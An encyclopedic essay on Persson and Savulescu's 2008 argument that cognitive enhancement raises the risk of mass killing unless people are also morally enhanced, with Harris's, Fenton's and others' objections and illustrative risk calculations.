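# Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper on the perils of cognitive enhancement

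## What the paper argues

"The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character ..." was published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2008 (volume 25, issue 3, pages 162–177). The philosophers Ingmar Persson of the University of Gothenburg and Julian Savulescu of the University of Oxford argue that the growth of knowledge puts the means of mass killing within reach of ever smaller groups. They see this as a reason against making people cleverer, which would speed up science, unless people also become morally better. The article belongs to the debate on human enhancement, a part of applied ethics about using medicine and technology to improve healthy people as well as to cure sick ones.

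Persson and Savulescu were responding to a question from the physicist Stephen Hawking. According to Varsity's *Hawking warns that humanity faces disaster from man-made threats*, Hawking asked internet users in 2006 how the human race could "sustain another 100 years" in a world in political, social and environmental chaos. He posted the question on Yahoo Answers, where it drew nearly 17,000 replies within days, according to CBS News' *Stephen Hawking Poses A Big Question*. BioEdge's *Mandatory moral enhancement may be needed to avert Apocalypse*, a news item on the paper, gives Hawking's own answer. He thought humanity would be safe in the long run only if it spread to other stars, which was at least a century away, and that until then perhaps we must hope that genetic engineering will make us "wise and less aggressive". Persson and Savulescu worried about what would happen if genetic engineering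 improved our intellects without reducing our aggression.

Persson had come close to this idea twenty years earlier. Persson (1988), in *Genvägen till bättre människor* (roughly "The Shortcut to Better People", with a pun on the Swedish word for gene), observed that concern for others usually fades with distance. People care most about themselves, then about family and acquaintances, then about people from the same town or region, and hardly at all about people on other continents. This narrow sympathy once helped people survive, but alongside modern weapons it had come to create hostility that could lead to a war ending all life on Earth. If it has strong genetic roots, Persson suggested, widening it may take genetic engineering. The 1988 article contains no warning about intelligence, and in it Persson defended raising a person of normal ability to the level of the gifted, on the same footing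 as repairing a deficit.

### Two kinds of enhancement

Cognitive enhancement is the improvement of memory, attention, learning or reasoning. Moral enhancement makes people more disposed to act rightly. Persson and Savulescu take the core moral dispositions to be altruism and a sense of justice, so for them moral enhancement means strengthening these two. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), a reply to a critic, they explain that altruism includes both the ability to imagine vividly what it is like to be someone else and a concern that the other person should feel good rather than suffer.

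Both cognitive and moral enhancement can be achieved by traditional means, which are upbringing, education and the handing down of knowledge, or by biomedical means such as drugs, implants and genetic change. School arithmetic is a traditional cognitive enhancement. As biomedical examples, the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton cites drugs for Alzheimer's disease and attention deficit disorders in an early response to the article, *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010). Persson and Savulescu had discussed these as possible "smart drugs" for memory and learning. Teaching a child not to hurt others is a traditional moral enhancement. A drug that made its taker more altruistic would be a biomedical one, a kind Persson and Savulescu later called moral bioenhancement.

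Persson and Savulescu think it is "bad for us that scientific knowledge continues to grow by traditional means", in words that Fenton quotes, and worse still if biomedical enhancement accelerates that growth. They consider the growth dangerous even without enhancement. Ordinary schools and universities trained the people who built the first nuclear weapons.

### The five claims

Persson and Savulescu sum up their argument in five claims. The philosopher John Harris, their most persistent early critic, quotes all five in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). In plainer words, the claims are as follows.

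1. Causing great harm is comparatively easy, and much easier than doing good on the same scale.
2. As science progresses, small groups and even single individuals become more and more able to harm millions of people, for example with nuclear or biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this progress up.
3. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of humanity is immoral enough to want to do such a thing. In a population as large as the Earth's there are still bound to be some such people, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
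4. Moral enhancement on the scale that would prevent this is not sufficiently possible now and is unlikely to become so in the near future.
5. Therefore scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, because it makes the misuse of ever more effective weapons likelier. Cognitive enhancement increases this badness by speeding progress up, until someone finds and applies effective means of moral enhancement.

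Claim 1, which Harris disputes, is that wrecking things is easier than protecting them at any level of technology, and claim 2 adds a trend. If claim 1 is true, a general rise in human power helps would-be destroyers more than would-be rescuers. The examples that Harris quotes from the article are mostly biological. Scientists had built the polio virus artificially, and others had modified mousepox so that it killed every mouse it infected. Persson and Savulescu feared that similar work on smallpox could produce a strain that would wipe out most or all of humanity. In their 2011 reply, they described the trend as the spread of destructive power to more people. A few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons around the middle of the twentieth century. In this century, perhaps millions of people will gain a comparable power through biological weapons, nanotechnology,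 artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism.

Persson and Savulescu argue that cognitive enhancement would speed up scientific discovery and its application. An attacker could benefit without taking any enhancing drug, as long as enhanced scientists somewhere had made the weapon cheaper or simpler to make and that knowledge had spread.

After the claims about what people will be able to do, claim 3 is about what some of them will want to do, and it rests on the size of the population. About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008. If one in a hundred million wanted to kill on this scale, there would be 67 of them, and halving that rate through moral improvement would still leave more than thirty. A moderate rise in average decency would therefore not be enough, and in a passage that Harris quotes, Persson and Savulescu call for a moral enhancement "which extends to all of us". They mention two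 other ways to remove the danger, a drastic cut in the human population and mass genetic screening and selection, but reject both because they see no morally acceptable way to make either effective enough.

The article ends by illustrating the same problem with the Deplorable Word, a curse in C. S. Lewis's children's stories that ends all life in the world except the speaker's. Persson and Savulescu write that if everyone knew the word, the world would probably not last long, and they suggest that biotechnology or nanotechnology may soon be its equivalent. They add that the only remedy may be to engineer ourselves so that we cannot speak it or never want to.

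Claim 4 is that the exception in claim 3 does not yet apply. Persson and Savulescu think that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so medicine could in principle change them. In practice, as Harris reports their view, treatment could do so "only to a very small extent". They also don't expect traditional means to close the gap. Their reason, as they restate it, is close to Persson's idea from 1988. For most of their history, humans lived in societies small enough for everybody to know everybody else, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Human moral psychology still fits those conditions, because technology has changed within a few generations, far too fast for evolution to keep up.

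Claim 5 follows from claims 2 to 4 even if claim 1 is false, because it is bad for more people to be able to kill millions, however many others can save millions. Claim 1 affects how heavily this drawback weighs against the benefits.

### The conclusion

Persson and Savulescu conclude that the danger is a reason against cognitive enhancement, and against the faster growth of knowledge it would bring, unless extensive moral enhancement accompanies it. This reason could be outweighed. They grant that there are reasons on the other side, including better protection against asteroids and epidemics, and say they have "not attempted to settle definitely the balance". Harris quotes this caveat and calls it disingenuous.

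Persson and Savulescu expect research on cognitive enhancement to continue whatever philosophers say about it, and they write that if it does, it "must be accompanied by research into moral enhancement". The "urgent imperative" of the title is therefore to look for ways of making people morally better. It does not require stopping research, though Fenton and Harris both read the argument as a case for slowing science down. If safe and effective moral enhancement ever exists, Persson and Savulescu would make it compulsory.

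In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese carefully restate the paper's conclusion as "at least one good reason" to consider opposing further cognitive enhancement while safe moral enhancement remains far off. But they also credit Persson and Savulescu with an imperative to pursue moral enhancement first. This goes further than the paper's stated conclusion, which allows research on both to proceed at the same time.

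### Savulescu's earlier position

The article startled readers partly because Savulescu was among the best-known defenders of human enhancement and had defended it as a duty. "Not only can we enhance, we should enhance", he wrote in a handbook chapter (Savulescu, in *Genetic Interventions and the Ethics of Enhancement of Human Beings*). The first of his three arguments there compares two couples. One couple has a child with a stunning intellect, who needs a cheap dietary supplement to keep it. They neglect to provide it, and the child becomes normal. The other couple has a normal child whom the same supplement would make brilliant, but they cannot be bothered to provide it. Savulescu holds that the second couple acts as wrongly as the first, because in both cases a child who could have had a stunning intellect does not have one. He argues that the same reasoning applies to biological interventions,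 so parents have a duty to enhance their children.

His second argument is from consistency. We already use schooling, diet and stimulating surroundings to improve children, and these change the brain too, so he sees no moral difference in changing it directly. His third argument is that we treat disease because health lets people lead good lives, and we have the same kind of reason to provide anything else that does so. Savulescu lists intelligence and memory among the traits that are useful in almost any life.

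The 2008 article would understandably puzzle someone who knew this chapter. Harris found it ironic that Savulescu, who had long opposed delays in medical innovation, now seemed to be recommending one. *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, an early commentary from the Oxford Martin School, mocks the apparent implication as a return to "bearskins and stone axes".

The two positions are nevertheless compatible. The argument about the two couples applies, in Savulescu's words, "when there are no other relevant moral considerations", and the risk of mass death is surely such a consideration. The chapter deals mainly with how well the enhanced person's life goes, while the article also considers the effects on other people. Fenton quotes its claim that "your cognitive enhancement is likely to be bad news for others". She thinks Savulescu's general duty to enhance is consistent with an upper limit on cognitive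 ability, past which people become too clever for their own good, but she doubts that he and Persson have shown where such a limit would lie. The other half of the 2008 argument, the case for moral enhancement, was already in the chapter, where Savulescu suggests that biology might one day be altered to promote empathy, sympathy, fairness and honesty.

### Douglas's case for moral enhancement

In *Moral Enhancement*, published in the same issue of the journal, the philosopher Thomas Douglas (2008) also defended moral enhancement, but without appealing to catastrophe. He argued against what he called the Bioconservative Thesis, the view that biomedical enhancement would be morally impermissible even if it were possible and legal. Many arguments for that view are based on harm to others. For instance, someone who makes herself more intelligent may outcompete unenhanced people for jobs. Douglas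 replied that this objection looks weak against moral enhancement, because better motives tend to benefit other people.

Douglas says that a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to give her morally better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. This definition doesn't specify whether she will act better, or which motives are good. Because moral theories disagree about which motives are good, Douglas looks for emotions that nearly any theory would count as bad motives or as obstacles to good ones. He calls these counter-moral emotions, and his two examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen good dispositions, while Douglas needs only to weaken bad ones.

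Douglas's test case is a man called Smith, who can take a pill to dampen an emotion and will have some bad motives if he does not take it. The pill has no side effects, and Smith chooses freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas then considers objections to Smith's motives, to the means and to the consequences. One objection is that a pill is unnatural. Douglas answers that if "unnatural" means "the product of intentional human action", then educating oneself out of a prejudice is unnatural too, and nobody objects to that. He concludes that it would probably be permissible for Smith to take the pill.

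Persson and Savulescu's case against cognitive enhancement is also an argument from harm to others, but the harm is mass death rather than lost jobs. Like Douglas, they exempt moral enhancement from the argument, but they need far more from moral enhancement than he does. Douglas needs only one permissible case to refute the claim that enhancement is always wrong, and he could build it around a single willing person. The people who matter in claim 3 want to kill on a huge scale, and they have little reason to volunteer for Smith's pill.

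## Is it easier to do great harm than great good?

Persson and Savulescu's example for claim 1 is the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, an American university, where a student killed 32 people. They write that he did so in a couple of minutes, and that it is "almost never possible" to save 32 lives in the same time.

Harris calls this "manifestly absurd". Someone who notices a fire in a school and raises the alarm may save more people than the Virginia Tech gunman killed, and just as fast. In December 2009 a passenger tried to set off a bomb on Flight 253 as it approached Detroit with 290 people aboard. Another passenger, the Dutch film director Jasper Schuringa, jumped on him and, with the cabin crew, dragged him to the front of the plane. Schuringa probably saved everyone on board, nine times as many people as the gunman killed. Harris also points out that giving 32 children polio vaccine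 on a lump of sugar takes about as long as the shooting did, and although vaccines took a long time to develop, handguns did too.

The polio comparison fails because most of the 32 children would have survived without the vaccine, so 32 doses do not save 32 lives. Flight 253 does refute the remark about 32 lives if "almost never" means that such rescues hardly ever happen at all. But it refutes claim 1 only if one spectacular rescue shows that saving lives is generally as easy as killing.

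Persson and Savulescu argue that it is easier to do great harm than great good, because chances to save many people are much rarer than chances to kill them. Most people who have a car and live in a town could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd. Hardly any of them could save as many whenever they chose, because many people would already have to be in danger and the driver would have to be in a position to end it. Schuringa, for example, could save 290 people only because somebody on his plane had a bomb.

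Charity is harder for Persson and Savulescu to explain. They estimate that most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies, while the number one person could kill "in the everyday run of things" has two digits. By their own figures, then, an ordinary well-off person can save many more people than he can kill, though saving them takes decades. They reply that the donor cannot take all the credit because he depends on special circumstances, namely vast global inequality and agencies that other people have built. For a fair comparison, they say, we would have to imagine a world without the laws and precautions that deter killing, and with "harm agencies" that offer deaths cheaply.

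This is less fair than it sounds, because the driver also depends on other people. Somebody built the car and the road, and the crowd gathered for its own reasons. If claim 1 is about what people can do in the world as it is, existing charities and laws both belong in the comparison. The car example supports the narrower claim that a person who wants to kill many people quickly can usually find a way, while a person who wants to save many people quickly usually has to wait for an emergency.

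Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, and nobody had to wait for an emergency to fight it. When the World Health Organization stepped up its eradication campaign in 1967, the disease still threatened 60 percent of the world's population, but ten years later it was gone. Harris argues that a permanent remedy goes on saving lives every year, so its benefits will probably match the disease's whole death toll eventually. He is surely right about the scale, since at the twentieth century's average of three million deaths a year, eradication would save 300 million lives every century.

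Persson and Savulescu answer by comparing the effort needed to eradicate smallpox with the effort needed to start an epidemic. Eradication took ten years and had to succeed in every country, including the worst governed. A deliberate epidemic, they argue, could kill as many people as eradication saved, much sooner, and starting one takes less medical knowledge than discovering a vaccine. Even if protecting people from smallpox were as easy as infecting them, an attacker could turn to another disease or weapon that was harder to block. That last point seems to me the best part of their answer because it does not depend on any particular disease. An attacker needs only one method that defenders have failed to block.

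### The house of cards

Persson and Savulescu also make a more general argument. A person stays alive only while countless conditions hold, so keeping her alive means keeping all of them in place, but removing any one is enough to kill her. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls when one card is removed.

It follows that there are far more ways to end a life than to preserve one, which is good support for claim 1. But Persson and Savulescu also conclude that killing someone does more harm than saving her does good, even where the two are equally easy. They reason that the killer deprives her of her whole future, while the rescuer can't take credit for all of that future because he supplies only one of the many things she needs to have it.

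This conflicts with their own definition of a benefit. They write that to benefit someone is to act so that she becomes better off than she would have been without the action. Suppose a woman pulls a ten-year-old boy out of a lake and he lives happily to eighty. Without her he would have had none of those seventy years, so by this definition she gave him all seventy. Someone who drowned him would have taken the same seventy. His parents, his doctors and the farmers who fed him would also have contributed to those years, but the same is true of the years the killer takes. The house of cards comparison explains why killing is easier, but it does not make a death count for more than a rescue.

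The same definition does help them answer another of Harris's charges, that claim 1 relies on a moral distinction between acts and omissions. They reply that merely not harming people does not benefit them. If it did, claim 1 would be false for a trivial reason, since nothing is easier than not killing anyone. The distinction would also be incoherent. Its defenders hold that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit him. If refraining from harm were a benefit, harming him would be one way of failing to benefit him, so harming could be worse than harming. One can accept this reply and still think that a harmful omission is as bad as a harmful act.

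None of this refutes the doomsday machine example. Harris imagines a "mad or bad individual" about to destroy the world at the touch of a button, and says that a good consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could save the world just as quickly by killing him first. Killing him is plainly an act, but Persson and Savulescu reply that it would still do less good than the machine would do harm. The madman would end worthwhile life on the planet forever, which they call ultimate harm. Killing him would not ensure that such life lasted forever, because another madman might try tomorrow or an asteroid might strike.

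Harris has the stronger argument here. Whoever kills the madman preserves exactly the future that the madman would have destroyed, so the good done equals the harm prevented. If an asteroid was going to end all life a year later anyway, the harm and the benefit both shrink to one year. Persson and Savulescu compare destroying the world with guaranteeing its survival, but a rescuer can do enormous good without providing that guarantee.

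Persson and Savulescu are right that nobody can guarantee that every attempt to do great harm will be stopped, and this matters when attempts are repeated. Guards who stop each attempt with 99 percent reliability have only about a 37 percent chance of stopping all of a hundred independent attempts. They have to succeed every time, even though stopping an attempt may do as much good as failing to stop it would do harm.

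### Harm without malice

Persson and Savulescu later used claim 1 in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024) to criticise William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues that improving the long-term future is one of the key moral priorities of our time. MacAskill is optimistic about that future because people sometimes do good things just because they are good, but rarely do bad things just because they are bad. Even the worst atrocities, he argues, were typically a means to something else or a side effect. He concludes that the best possible future is much more likely than the worst.

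Persson and Savulescu accept what he says about motives but reject the optimism. People favour themselves and those close to them, and because harming is so easy, they are liable to do great damage to others for small benefits to this group. A government might use nuclear weapons just to gain power, without valuing destruction for its own sake. Mistakes also tend to do harm, because there are many more ways to damage a working system than to improve it. The results often last, since a death needs none of the constant upkeep that a good life does.

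In the 2008 paper, the danger came mainly from a few people who would want to kill millions. In the wider argument, it comes from nearly everyone, so the rarity of malice is less reassuring. But if side effects and mistakes usually outweighed the good that people intend, centuries of new technology should have made human life worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, judges the overall effect so far to be "overwhelmingly positive", citing the rise in incomes and life expectancy over the last two centuries.

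One explanation is that people notice their mistakes and copy what works. This protects them from harms they survive, but not from a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. Bostrom thinks luck is why humanity has so far avoided a technology that would cause such a disaster. The 2024 argument is therefore much more convincing about rare, irreversible disasters than about ordinary human affairs.

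### One in a million

Claims 2 and 3 concern how many people could cause a catastrophe and how many of those would want to. An invented example shows how these numbers combine. Suppose that *n* people could cause a catastrophe, and that each independently has a probability *p* of attempting it in some fixed period. The chance that a given person makes no attempt is 1 − *p*, so the chance that nobody makes an attempt is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

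| Capable people | *p* = one in a million | *p* = one in ten million | *p* = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 63% | 1% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p*. Down the first column, the chance of an attempt rises from remote to nearly certain, although no individual becomes more dangerous. This is the worry behind claim 2. The bottom row bears on claim 3. Making each of ten million people ten times less likely to attempt a catastrophe would be an extraordinary moral achievement, but it would still leave a 63 percent chance that somebody would try. To lower that chance to 1 percent, each person would have to become a thousand times less likely to make an attempt than at the start.

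Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a formula of the same kind to estimate how long a civilization survives once many of its members can end it. As a rough guide to how many people might be able to exploit a future biological discovery, he counted the people who had written at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of 180,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, the median survival time is 3.8 years. With 2,755 such people, it is 251 years. If their number started at 2,755 and grew by 2 percent a year, the median would fall to about 90 years by Sotos's formula for a growing number of capable people.

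In a variant of the calculation, one of the 2,755 people has a 15 percent chance per year and the others stay at one in a million, which lowers the median from 251 years to 4.2. A treatment that made everyone except this person kinder would have almost no effect.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to his "apocalyptic residual", people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if it did them great harm. Their motives might be hatred, revenge, delusion or mere curiosity. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. These cases support claim 3's assumption that such people exist, but they don't show how common they are among those with the necessary skills. Long scientific training may put most of them off, though it may also attract a few who want the skills for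 this purpose.

The simple formula counts all attempts, including those that fail. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a catastrophe with ten million capable people and *p* at one in a million would fall from 99.995 percent to 9.5 percent. Defences and policing that stopped 99 attempts in 100 would reduce the risk as much as making everyone a hundred times less likely to try. Sotos assumes that every attempt succeeds, but he counts only people who can both obtain and deliver a weapon, so better defences reduce their number.

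Defence and policing also affect claim 2, because knowledge can spread much further than the power to use it. The basic design of nuclear weapons, for example, has been comparatively well known for decades, yet according to Bostrom only nine states have them, and no other group is believed ever to have had one. Bomb material is hard to produce, and governments have worked to keep it scarce. Persson and Savulescu worry about stray plutonium from the former Soviet Union, but the "dirty bombs" they describe would scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and would kill far fewer people. Biological weapons fit claim 2 better, since a contagious agent spreads by itself.

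Another weakness of the formula is that it treats *p* as known. Suppose we think it equally likely that *p* is one in a million or one in a billion. The chance of at least one attempt among ten million people is then about 50 percent. Using the average of the two values would give over 99 percent, which is far too high.

Even allowing for uncertainty about how destructive a weapon would be, modest moral improvement would probably reduce the risk only slightly. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easily used weapons of mass destruction by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether such a weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could vary by several powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers would prevent devastation in only a small part of that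 range. For example, if one attacker is enough, halving the number helps only if no willing attackers remain.

### The global village idiot

Harris accepts that one bad person may be able to ruin things for everybody else, but complains that Persson and Savulescu write almost as if wickedness were the only danger. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* they had used themselves. Rees warned that someone "merely incompetent rather than malign" could cause a disaster, and later remarked that a global village will have its global village idiots, of whom "just one could be too many". Harris also cites the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where better motives would not have made a careless operator competent.

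Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is a danger and say that they discussed negligence in 2008. They concentrated on wickedness because they were arguing for moral enhancement. They explain that Claim 3 is only that such enhancement is necessary for removing the danger, not that it is sufficient, so incompetence could be just as great a problem even if the claim is true.

This answers the charge that they overlooked incompetence, but "necessary" is still too strong. Claim 3 omits policing and technical defences, which could in principle stop a malicious person without improving his character. Bostrom considers extremely effective preventive policing a more general answer to this kind of threat than changing people's motives, although it might require constant surveillance of everyone. Persson and Savulescu would need to show that such measures must fail or that their drawbacks would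 be too great.

How much moral enhancement could achieve also depends on how much of the danger comes from malice rather than error. Suppose malice and error each account for half of the one-in-a-million chance in the example. Removing all malice from ten million capable people would still leave a 99.3 percent chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe by mistake, unless something else prevented it.

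## Does the danger count against cognitive enhancement?

According to claim 5, scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and more so if cognitive enhancement speeds it up. Readers have variously taken this to mean that faster science has a drawback, that it does more harm than good, or that people should slow science down.

Something can have a drawback and still do more good than harm. The cancer drug cisplatin can damage hearing, but many patients are better off for taking it. Even when something has done more harm than good, stopping it can be unwise. A patient who should never have started on a strong sedative may still have to come off it slowly, because stopping suddenly can cause seizures.

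Claim 5 is only that cognitive enhancement has a drawback, which even the critics can accept. Fenton agrees that if cognitive enhancement makes it likelier that a few people will destroy humanity, that is a strong reason against it. But other sentences in the 2008 paper go further. Fenton quotes one in which Persson and Savulescu write that even if the expected benefits of cognitive enhancement exceed the expected harms, there may be reasons against it "to do ultimately with the very survival of humanity itself". Harris quotes their warning of "an unacceptable increase of the risk of death and disaster", which only a moral enhancement of everybody could eliminate. He infers that they want cognitive enhancement to wait until everybody has been morally enhanced. In the plainest sentence, quoted in a commentary by the science journalist Ronald Bailey that the Oxford Martin School republished,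 Persson and Savulescu say that the growth of knowledge "will be instrumentally bad for us on the whole".

In their 2011 reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu point to the words "in one respect" and to their statement that they had not settled the balance of benefits and harms. They admit that the passage he relies on could mean what he takes it to mean in some contexts, but call that reading uncharitable in theirs. This defence is weak, because an unacceptable risk is ordinarily one that the benefits do not justify, and people say "on the whole" after weighing the good against the bad. Fenton and Harris therefore had good grounds for finding in the paper the view that faster science does more harm than good, but weaker grounds for finding a recommendation to slow science down, since neither of them quotes one.

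By 2011 Persson and Savulescu had moved towards the stronger view. They report speculating in a separate paper that technological development became worse, all things considered, about half a century earlier, when it first gave people the means of causing ultimate harm. They think it will remain so for as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly. They do not extend this judgement back to the Stone Age.

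Persson and Savulescu are judging whether the risk was worth taking, so the benefits of those fifty years, including the end of smallpox, cannot alone refute their speculation, even if they make it seem absurd. Someone who plays Russian roulette for money and survives has made a terrible bet, even though he ends up richer. Persson and Savulescu would still have to show that the risk was large enough, or deserves enough weight, to make this a bad bet too.

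### The lottery

The 2008 paper uses a lottery to try to show this. As Fenton reports it, a player has a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of gaining a small amount. Persson and Savulescu say it would be "almost crazy" to play, and Fenton says this verdict contradicts standard decision theory.

In fact, standard decision theory agrees with it. If the player owns *W* and can win *g*, the expected change in wealth is 0.02*g* − 0.01*W*, which is negative whenever *g* is less than half of *W*. Someone with $100,000 who stood to win $1,000 would lose $980 on average by playing, so they could reasonably refuse without any special aversion to ruin.

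A prize equal to the player's whole wealth, *W*, would be a better test. The expected gain is then 0.01*W*, or $1,000 in this example, and many people would still refuse. Refusing can be consistent with standard decision theory, which recommends maximising expected utility, not expected money. A second $100,000 usually improves a person's life less than losing the first would damage it. If utility is the square root of wealth, the player should refuse to enter for any prize smaller than 1.25*W*. To show that ruin deserves extra weight beyond this, Persson and Savulescu would need a lottery that has positive expected utility and still seems crazy to enter.

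The lottery also differs from the choice about science in how likely the gain is. Persson and Savulescu write that scientific advances will "almost certainly" bring a small increase in an already high quality of life, while marginally raising the risk of an early death. In the lottery, the gain is only twice as likely as the loss. Suppose that an advance improves the rest of a person's life by a fraction *s* and adds a probability *d* of losing it all. The expected value of that life is then multiplied by (1 − *d*)(1 + *s*), so it rises whenever *s* is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is roughly *d* for small risks. A 1 percent improvement would justify an added risk of one in a thousand, and people accept bets of this kind whenever they drive somewhere for pleasure.

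Gunson and McLachlan object in *Risk, Russian-roulette and lotteries* that Persson and Savulescu confuse risk with uncertainty. A lottery player faces a risk in the strict sense because the odds are known, whereas nobody knows the odds that faster science will end in disaster. This is a fair criticism of the lottery analogy, but not knowing the odds is no reason to assume they are low.

Fenton's own objection is that the argument underestimates the benefits of enhancement. The words "our already high quality of life" may describe well-off people in rich countries, but many others live with disease, disability, crop failure or a deteriorating environment, and science could greatly improve their lives. Following the philosopher Allen Buchanan, she adds that even the well-off may need further advances just to keep what they have. Buchanan also points out that some enhancements have network effects,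 meaning each person gains more from them when others have them too. Literacy is an example, since being able to write is of little use where nobody else can read. Opponents of enhancement tend to count its benefits as private and its risks as social, and so leave out benefits of this kind.

In 2011, Persson and Savulescu replied to Fenton that their argument depends on giving special weight to even very slight risks of a major catastrophe, not on undervaluing science. The philosopher Vojin Rakić illustrates the attitude behind this weighting in *The Choice Between Moral Enhancement and Ultimate Harm*. He suggests that raising the probability of ultimate harm from zero to 5 percent could horrify people, while raising it from 5 to 10 percent might hardly change how frightened they are.

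This attitude does not help the case against cognitive enhancement, because nuclear weapons have already raised the probability of ultimate harm above zero, and a further rise would matter less by this standard. The size of the loss is a better reason to give the risk special weight. Ultimate harm would mean the loss of everyone now alive and every future generation, so even a tiny chance of it is very bad in ordinary expected-value terms. Some benefits of science, such as the end of smallpox, also last for all future generations. But cognitive enhancement would mostly bring such benefits sooner, and having them a century early is worth little compared with having a future at all.

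### Danger without enhancement

If slight risks of ultimate harm deserve special weight, so do the risks of doing without enhancement. Fenton gives the example of climate change, which she suggests may threaten human survival. She thinks cognitive enhancement might produce scientists able to reverse the effects of carbon, or economists able to sell alternative energy to "brighter politicians". She writes that without enhancement we will almost certainly not find a solution.

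That claim is much too strong. Unenhanced engineers developed solar and wind power, and much of the remaining work is persuading people to make sacrifices for strangers and later generations. Persson and Savulescu blame the slow progress on people's partiality towards those near them in space and time, which is a moral failing. Climate change is therefore at least as good an example for them as for Fenton.

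Asteroids and epidemics are better examples for her argument, and Harris adds engineered diseases, for which enhanced scientists might find antidotes. An engineered plague is just as deadly when it succeeds because nobody found a treatment in time. Anyone who cares above all about preventing ultimate harm should want to know whether cognitive enhancement makes it more or less likely overall, and giving special weight to preventing it does not help answer that question.

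Fenton also argues that science has yet to provide moral bioenhancement itself. She quotes Persson and Savulescu's concession that a rapid moral enhancement "could only be effected if significant scientific advances were made". Slowing science would therefore prolong the time in which people have terrible weapons and unimproved motives, while speeding it up would give them worse weapons. Fenton calls this a "damned if you do, damned if you don't" dilemma and thinks the benefits of science resolve it. Bailey considers it an argument for "going full steam ahead".

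Whether he is right depends on what cognitive enhancement would speed up most. Suppose the risk of ultimate harm is 1 percent a year until effective moral enhancement arrives and zero afterward, and that at the present pace this will take 40 years. Cognitive enhancement might halve the wait, but it might also double the annual risk by spreading weapons faster. The table gives the chance of ultimate harm before moral enhancement arrives.

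| Wait for moral enhancement | Annual risk of 1% | Annual risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 33% | 55% |
| 20 years | 18% | 33% |

If cognitive enhancement only shortened the wait for moral enhancement, it would nearly halve the danger. If it only spread weapons, the danger would rise from one in three to more than one in two. If it did both, the danger would stay the same. These figures are invented, but they show that Bailey's conclusion is too quick. There is also some reason to expect faster science to advance weapons more than moral enhancement. One laboratory can make a new pathogen, but a moral enhancement would have to pass long trials and then reach nearly everyone. Cleverer scientists could do little to speed up either step.

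### The costs of delay

Harris thinks that waiting for moral enhancement would itself kill people, because during the delay, he writes, premature deaths accumulate day by day from causes that cognitive enhancement might have helped to prevent. He compares this to the social historian Barrington Moore Jr.'s argument that people who condemn the terror of the French Revolution should also count the unnecessary deaths that the old social order caused every year. Likewise, anyone who counts the deaths that faster science might cause should also count the deaths that a delay would fail to prevent.

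Harris accepts that caution would be right if haste led to more deaths than delay. Suppose that a 50-year delay would lead to a million deaths a year, or 50 million in total. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so a delay that achieved this would save more lives than it lost. If the delay lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save 8 million lives on average, fewer than it lost. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger, provided that delay did make extinction less likely.

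Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. Harris would rather rely on science, which has a record of preventing disease and lengthening lives, than on a moral enhancement that may never arrive. That impressive record comes from a time when very few people could have destroyed the world, and according to claim 2, many more will be able to in the future.

Harris also asks, half in jest, whether he should sabotage his most talented students, since education improves minds too. This is a good objection to a policy of holding back cognitive progress in general, but it does not count against the claim that such progress has a drawback. Good teaching could have the same drawback without being wrong.

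Persson and Savulescu reply that they never proposed a pause. They think finding means of moral bioenhancement is urgent, so it would "hardly be coherent" for them to hold back research that might be necessary to find those means in time. They add that humanity almost certainly can't undo its destructive power and that the only hope now is to control its use. They see no reason we can't have both kinds of enhancement, since cognitive enhancement could accelerate research, including research into moral bioenhancement.

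So by 2011 Persson and Savulescu hold that technology has become worse on balance but that science should continue. The two views are consistent, as in the case of the patient on sedatives. But cognitive enhancement speeds up research only once scientists use it, which means using it before moral enhancement exists. Persson and Savulescu had called the resulting risk unacceptable in 2008. Their 2011 position makes sense only if going without the faster research would be even more dangerous, which they do not try to show.

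Rakić argues that when Persson and Savulescu (2008) say moral enhancement must "accompany" cognitive enhancement, they mean "precede". This reading fits the passage about eliminating the risk, which concerns the use of enhancement, but not the demand that research on one should accompany research on the other. Rakić (2012), in *The Current Debate*, also finds the reply to Fenton largely successful, but complains that it did not answer her point that moral bioenhancement needs scientific progress. The proposal to have both, in the reply to Harris, does answer it.

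### Choosing what to enhance

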